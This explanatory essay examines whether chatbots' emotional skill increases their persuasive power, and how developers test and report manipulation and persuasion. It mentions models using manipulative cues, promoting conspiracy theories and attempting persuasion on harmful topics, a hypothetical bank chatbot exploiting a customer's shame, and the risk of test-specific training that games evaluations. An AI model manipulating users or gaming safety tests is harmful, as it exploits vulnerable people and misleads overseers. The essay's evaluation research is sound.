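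Before measuring persuasion, researchers need to confirm on an independent test that the versions of a model differ in emotional skill. Wang and colleagues used the same kind of simulated user for training and testing, so their model may partly have learned to please the simulator. Its score rose by 66 points in emotional support but by 24 in everyday chat. A more convincing check would have real people talk to each version and report whether it understood what they felt and wanted.

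A version trained to improve people's moods may also just become warmer. A third version could use equally kind language but ignore what each person has revealed, for example by offering everyone the same reassurance. Comparing it with the skilled version would separate the effect of skill from the effect of warmth. The earlier experiments give little reason to think that warmth has a large effect.

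Finally, researchers would randomly assign people to a version or to an active control, measure their beliefs before and after, and count who books a test. If belief ratings have a standard deviation of 20 points after accounting for people's first answers, researchers would need about 1,570 people per version to detect a 2-point difference between two versions with 80% power. With the same sample, they could detect a 5-percentage-point difference in bookings if about half of the people book.

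The result would support a link if the skilled version changed beliefs or raised bookings more than both the less skilled and the merely warm versions, especially if it did so with another base model too. It would be evidence against a useful link if people clearly noticed the difference in skill but the confidence interval ruled out a gain of more than a point or two. If people didn't notice the difference, or the interval was wide, the question would remain open.

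Fixing the facts could hide part of the effect of emotional skill, because a skilled persuader may use what it learns about a person to choose better facts. For example, the teacher might care more about hearing his grandchildren than about the size of the device. A second pair of conditions could therefore let each version choose the same number of facts from the list. If skill helped only in those conditions, its benefit would come from choosing what to say.

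### A six-week trial with 13 people

One existing study resembles this design. *Invisible Impact of Empathy on Behavioral Change* (Li, Liang and colleagues, 2026) describes three WhatsApp coaches built on GPT-4o to encourage physical activity. All three had the same core content. One was instructed not to be empathetic, one used GPT-4o's ordinary manner, and one looked for openings for empathy, such as "I could have done better", and responded in ways modelled on health professionals. Each participant used all three, a week at a time, over six weeks.

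People reported an average of 4,741 steps a day with the non-empathetic coach, 5,217 with the standard one and 4,885 with the most empathetic one, but the differences were not significant. Their intention to follow the advice grew faster with the most empathetic coach than with the non-empathetic one, by about 0.08 points a week on a 5-point scale (p = 0.031). However, their average intention was slightly lower with the most empathetic coach (4.23) than with the non-empathetic one (4.36).

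Participants also didn't rate the most empathetic coach as significantly more empathetic. Li and colleagues suggest that empathy may influence people who don't consciously notice it, but the change may also have been too weak to matter. With 13 people and several outcomes, one or two significant results could easily be due to chance. The trial began with 33 people, and 16 left before trying all three coaches, so the results may not apply to people who found a coach irritating.

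### Three hypotheses

Emotional skill could make a chatbot more persuasive in general, only with certain people or topics, or only when someone has instructed it to persuade. The same experiment could distinguish these possibilities if it covered several topics and only half of the chatbots had instructions to persuade.

| Hypothesis | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Skill helps in general | The skilled version has a similar advantage across people, topics and instructions | No advantage on average, or an advantage in only one setting |
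| Skill helps with certain people or topics | A larger advantage in groups or topics named in advance, which appears again in a new sample | Similar advantages everywhere, or differences that disappear in a new sample |
| Skill helps only with an instruction to persuade | An advantage with the instruction and none without it | Similar advantages with and without it |

The general hypothesis looks doubtful for political persuasion, since better listening didn't help human canvassers and the deep canvassing prompt made AI less persuasive. Skill could still matter when a feeling stops someone from acting, as with the teacher's embarrassment. Researchers would need to name such cases in advance, because searching enough subgroups will turn up a difference by chance.

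The third hypothesis is plausible because a chatbot's goal can matter a great deal, as it did in the bookshop. Without an instruction to persuade, a skilled chatbot might notice the teacher's reluctance and tell him there is no hurry, which could make him less likely to book. Its skill would then have opposite effects with and without that instruction, and the average effect could be close to zero.

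To detect a 2-point difference between the advantage with the instruction and the advantage without it, researchers would need about 12,600 people across the four groups, four times as many as they would need to compare two versions. That is a large experiment, but the two petition experiments together had more participants.

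## Whether emotional skill scores and persuasive effects should be reported together

AI developers publish test results for their models in documents called system cards or model cards. Many also have a safety framework, a policy on which dangers they test for and what they will do if a model is too capable. These documents include some results on manipulation and some on how models respond to distress. But no developer appears to publish an emotional skill score alongside a persuasive effect for the same model.

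### What developers report now

Google DeepMind (2025) added harmful manipulation to its safety framework in September 2025. Two months later, its *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) included an early version of Akbulut and colleagues' experiments, in which 610 people in the UK either read flashcards or talked to a Gemini model told to persuade them.

Gemini 3 Pro and the older Gemini 2.5 Pro both changed beliefs and behaviour more than the flashcards did on most measures, and the two models did not differ significantly. Neither came near the alert threshold, the level at which Google DeepMind would investigate further. Gemini 3 Pro used manipulative cues more often than Gemini 2.5 Pro, whether or not it had instructions to persuade, but Google DeepMind found no evidence that this made it more effective.

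The experiment was too small to rule out a useful difference between the models. In total, 421 people talked to an AI. Even with 421 people per model, the experiment could have reliably detected only a gap of at least nine or ten percentage points in an outcome such as petition signing, assuming that about 40% of people sign.

xAI tests manipulation without any human participants. In a word game called MakeMeSay, one model has 15 turns to get another to say a secret codeword, without using the word itself or letting the other model guess it. According to xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026), Grok 4.20 won 8% of its games against a version of Grok 3 Mini, compared with 13% for Grok 4. The company concludes that the new model does not pose significant risks from advanced persuasion. That is weak reassurance, because Grok 4 was also bad at the game, yet it was very effective at promoting conspiracy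 theories to people in Costello and colleagues' experiments.

OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) introduced tests of how its models respond to users who are in mental distress or emotionally reliant on them. OpenAI reported that an update developed with more than 170 mental health experts had reduced unsatisfactory responses by 65% to 80%. Its *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) included the MentalHealthBench benchmark and conversations with simulated users. These tests cover only one part of emotional skill, responding appropriately to distress, and OpenAI treats them as safety tests.

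Akbulut and colleagues list Anthropic and Meta among the developers that mention manipulation or related ideas in their public documents. FAR.AI, an outside research group, tests the propensity of models, including Anthropic's, by measuring how often they attempt persuasion on controversial or harmful topics. In August 2025, even the most cautious model it tested made an attempt in about a quarter of the clearly harmful cases. A follow-up, *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, reports near-zero rates on such topics for Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.1, while Gemini had become worse. A refusal is good news, but it doesn't show how persuasive the model would be if someone got around its safeguards.

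*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, from the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, sorts models into coloured risk zones as well as reporting scores. It places most of the 18 models tested in the yellow zone for persuasion and manipulation, which means they need stronger safeguards and controlled release. A model succeeds on the test by causing a large shift in the opinion of a person or another AI model, so an honest argument could move it towards the yellow zone just as a manipulative one could.

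### OpenAI's removal of persuasion

OpenAI originally tracked persuasion as one of four risk categories, along with cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction and model autonomy, but dropped it in April 2025. Under its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI tracks a capability only if the risk is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. "Severe" means killing or gravely injuring thousands of people, or causing hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage.

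OpenAI said that persuasion did not meet these criteria, but did not specify which ones it failed. It also said that many of the problems need society-wide solutions, and that it would continue to prohibit political manipulation with its products, investigate influence operations, and study what it calls its models' "persuasive and relational capabilities."

Persuasion would have to cause very large losses to meet the definition of severe harm. If a chatbot talked a million people into wasting £100 each, the £100 million loss would be a serious scandal but far below the hundreds of billions of dollars in the definition. OpenAI's decision therefore implies only that the company handles persuasion under other policies, not that persuasion is harmless.

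Shyam Krishna of the policy research institute RAND Europe suggested to Fortune (2025) that OpenAI might now be treating persuasion as a matter for society and regulators instead of a core risk. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz accepted that society has to deal with part of the problem, but he did not think this excused OpenAI from doing its share. He also pointed to the old framework's "critical" level, at which a model could get almost anyone to act on a belief against their own interests. A model that persuasive could plausibly cause severe harm even by the new definition, so Mowshowitz has a good case for continuing to watch for one.

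OpenAI has since returned manipulation to its list of risks in another document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote partly to comply with EU and Californian rules. The framework covers influence operations, election interference and other campaigns to manipulate public opinion. OpenAI sets three tiers of risk for cyberattacks, for weapons and for loss of control, but none for manipulation. It argues that monitoring after release may be a better response than testing models beforehand. The tracked categories in OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) are still biology and chemistry, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement.

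Monitoring is a sensible way to catch a network of fake accounts, which a test before release could not find. But only a controlled experiment can show how much the conversations changed people's beliefs.

### What European rules require

The EU's AI Act bans subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques that distort people's behaviour, as well as the exploitation of vulnerabilities such as age or disability. Both bans apply only where significant harm results or is likely. Developers don't have to publish persuasive effects to comply, and a large effect would not prove that they had broken the law. For example, a chatbot that used honest arguments to persuade thousands of people to get a useful vaccine would have a large effect and do no harm.

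The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models is voluntary but more demanding. It treats harmful manipulation as one of four main systemic risks that companies must assess, and signatories promise to adopt a "state-of-the-art" safety framework. The code defines "state-of-the-art" as going "beyond best practice", as quoted by the AI evaluation organisation METR (2025). Under METR's reference framework, which is based on the code and Californian law, developers compare their results with risk tiers before deciding whether to release a model.

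Neither the EU AI Act nor its code of practice requires an emotional skill score. The state of the art in assessing manipulation is open to dispute, since Google DeepMind runs experiments on people and OpenAI prefers monitoring. Companies send full model reports to the EU's AI Office, but the public may see only a summary.

### Reasons to report them together

Nobody seems to have formally proposed reporting the two measures together, so most of the arguments for and against it are inferences from the research, not positions that companies or researchers have taken.

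One reason to report emotional skill scores and persuasive effects together is that a chatbot can use the same skill to comfort people or exploit them. Suppose a bank's chatbot notices that a customer changes the subject whenever his overdraft comes up. If it recognises that he is ashamed, it can mention free debt advice without making him feel judged. Or it can offer him an expensive loan and point out that he won't have to discuss it with anyone. A test that only checks whether the chatbot recognised his shame would give it the same score in both cases.

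The potential for emotional skill to do harm isn't enough by itself to justify reporting it with persuasive effects, because nearly every useful ability can also do harm. Knowledge can be used to mislead people as well as inform them, and in the experiments on political persuasion, the amount of information a chatbot gave predicted its effect better than emotional strategies did. By the same argument, a developer should therefore prioritize reporting a knowledge test with its persuasion results over reporting an emotional skill test with them.

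A better argument for reporting the two together is that people see only praise in an emotional skill score when it appears alone. A care home choosing a companion chatbot might assume that the model ranked first for emotional intelligence is safe for lonely residents. But the test did not measure whether the model pressures people or changes their decisions. A persuasion result next to the score would at least show the care home that the model's influence on residents is a separate question.

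That argument holds even if the two measures are unrelated. The care home needs both numbers because nobody knows how closely they are related. If emotional skill predicted persuasive effect perfectly, the home would need only one, since it could work out the other.

Paired results would also help researchers find out whether emotional skill scores and persuasive effects are correlated. By the earlier calculation, detecting a moderate correlation in noisy data could take about 59 models. If eight developers each published paired results for two models a year, using the same tests, researchers would have enough data in just under four years. Models will change a great deal in that time, so an experiment that varies one model's emotional skill would still be a faster and better test.

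### Objections and replies

Researchers can find out whether emotional skill and persuasion are related only by measuring both. Akbulut and colleagues learned that the frequency of manipulative cues was a poor guide to persuasion only because they had recorded both for the same model. The link between emotional skill and persuasion is unproven, so developers could go to a lot of trouble to measure a relationship that may not exist. But a similar result for emotional skill would still be useful, because developers would then know that they can make chatbots more understanding without making them much more persuasive. This is a good reason to collect paired data, but it doesn't justify requiring every developer to do so.

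Reporting emotional skill scores and persuasive effects together could also mislead people into thinking that one causes the other. Reports should include results that suggest other explanations, such as how many factual claims the model made, and should never combine the scores into one. This would help more than a footnote about correlation and causation, since most people will see the figures in a headline or a chart. Some readers would still draw the wrong conclusion, so this is a strong objection to publishing just the two numbers.

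Human experiments are slow, and developers release new models often. OpenAI argues that frequent releases require automated tests that can keep up, supplemented by occasional "deep dives". Paying 1,000 people £12 an hour for a 20-minute experiment costs a fairly modest £4,000, before the recruitment company's fees. Design, ethical review and analysis take longer and probably cost more. A developer could reasonably run the experiment once for each major model and repeat it only after a large change. Google DeepMind already takes a similar approach to repeating its main safety assessments. Simulated users would be quicker but are too unreliable to replace people.

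Another difficulty is that a model has no single persuasive effect to report. A change of prompt nearly halved GPT-5's effect in Chen, Kalla and Le's experiments, and the DeepMind study's results varied by topic. Emotional skill scores also vary, with the test and the language, and people publish them anyway. Developers could agree on a few topics and prompts and publish the results for each instead of an average. But a fixed set of topics would tempt them to train their models to argue less persuasively on those topics alone.

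Finally, publishing a model's persuasive effect could advertise it to political consultants and fraudsters, who would be interested to learn that it changes opinions twice as much as another model. Withholding the figures gives only limited protection, because anyone with a few thousand pounds can run a similar comparison, and academics already publish such rankings. Still, a developer could avoid making persuasive models easier to find by giving regulators the exact results and prompts and publishing only broad bands, such as the Shanghai laboratory's coloured zones. Bands would be less useful for studying the link between emotional skill and persuasion, so independent researchers would need access to the full data.

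Developers also have an incentive to make their models look harmless, which they could do by testing them with a weak prompt. OpenAI treats the result of a one-off test as a lower bound on what a model can do, because users may find better ways to prompt it. A low persuasive effect is therefore difficult to interpret unless the developer describes how hard it tried to get a high one.

### Four ways to report the results

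| Option | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Separate reports | Costs little, and each kind of test can improve independently | Results often cover different models or versions |
| Paired scores | Quick to read | Suggests that emotional skill causes the persuasive effect |
| Full profile | Shows where the measures disagree | Takes longer to produce and is easy to quote selectively |
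| Reporting only above a threshold | Limits paperwork and unwanted advertising | Hides most of the data needed to study the link |

Reporting emotional skill scores and persuasive effects separately is close to current practice. Separate reports would be more useful if developers and outside testers named the exact model version and its instructions, so that other people could match the two sets of results. This would take little effort, and people would not have to agree on whether emotional skill and persuasion are linked.

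A single score for emotional skill and a single persuasive effect would each hide too much, though the pair would be the easiest format for the public to use. In the test by Lubrano and colleagues, for example, Claude Opus 4.7 had one of the best composite scores, but it got almost nothing right when asked what had felt wrong in conversations that users rated as a poor fit. A single persuasive effect would combine attitudes with behaviour, and results from different topics.

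A full profile would include several emotional skill results, effects on attitudes and behaviour, the model's propensity to manipulate, and the accuracy of its claims. Reporting these together is worthwhile. For example, either propensity or efficacy alone would have given an incomplete comparison between Gemini 3 Pro and its predecessor.

Google DeepMind's rules for informing governments resemble the threshold option. Under its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), the company aims to share relevant information with authorities if a model reaches a critical capability level and poses a serious risk to public safety that the company has not brought under control. A model reaches the critical level for manipulation when it can change beliefs and behaviour enough to cause harm on a severe scale. The framework also has lower "tracked" levels for significant but less severe risks, though not yet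 for manipulation.

A threshold for severe harm is a sensible trigger for emergency action but a poor rule for deciding what to publish. When told to persuade, Salvi and colleagues' chatbots got most people to pick a sponsored book. Few people would call that a severe harm, but shoppers, regulators and companies that build chatbots could all want to know about it.

The full profile seems best for major models, at least as a trial by a few developers. Smaller developers could publish separate results with enough detail for others to match them.

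### An invented profile

Suppose a developer tests a new model, Larch 2, on 2,100 UK adults. The developer randomly assigns 700 people to discuss one of six public policies with a version told to persuade them, 700 to discuss one of the policies with a version not told to persuade them, and 700 to talk with the model about an unrelated subject. The model and all its results are invented.

| Measure | Invented result |
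|---|---|
| Recognising users' moods, with partial credit | 0.27 (other models: 0.23 to 0.28) |
| Predicting which reply a user prefers | 0.64 (guessing: 0.50) |
| Attitude effect when told to persuade | +9 points on a 0–100 scale (95% interval 7 to 11) |
| Attitude effect without that instruction | +1 point (−1 to 3) |
| Petition signing when told to persuade | +6 pp (1 to 11) |
| Donation from a £1 bonus when told to persuade | +2p (−2 to 6) |
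| Replies containing a manipulative cue | 12% when told to persuade, 3% otherwise |
| Accurate claims when told to persuade | 84% of about 14 claims per conversation |

The developer did not vary Larch 2's emotional skill, so the experiment doesn't show whether that skill contributed to the 9-point effect. The 14 claims per conversation are at least as good an explanation. A newspaper could still combine the second and third rows into the headline "Emotionally intelligent AI changes minds". At 84% accuracy, a typical conversation contains about two false claims.

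The 3% figure is also easy to misread because it counts replies, not conversations. If cues appeared independently in 3% of replies, a ten-reply conversation would have a 26% chance of containing at least one (1 − 0.97<sup>10</sup>). If cues clustered, fewer conversations would contain any, but those that did would contain more. The developer should therefore report the share of conversations with cues as well as the share of replies.

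The interval for donations includes zero, but the result is also compatible with an extra 6p per person, three times the estimate, so it doesn't show that Larch 2 can't raise money. A rival model that changes attitudes by only 6 points could be just as persuasive as Larch 2 if it was tested on immigration, where many people already have firm opinions, so the lower figure alone wouldn't support a developer's claim that its model is less persuasive.

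The result in the fourth row is an average for paid volunteers who had one short conversation about public policy. The care home might find this result the most reassuring, since the home has no plans to tell Larch 2 to persuade anyone. But if the developer excluded people with a mental illness, as Sabour and colleagues did, the result provides very little evidence about how Larch 2 affects a depressed resident who talks to it every night and has started asking it whether to let her daughter visit.
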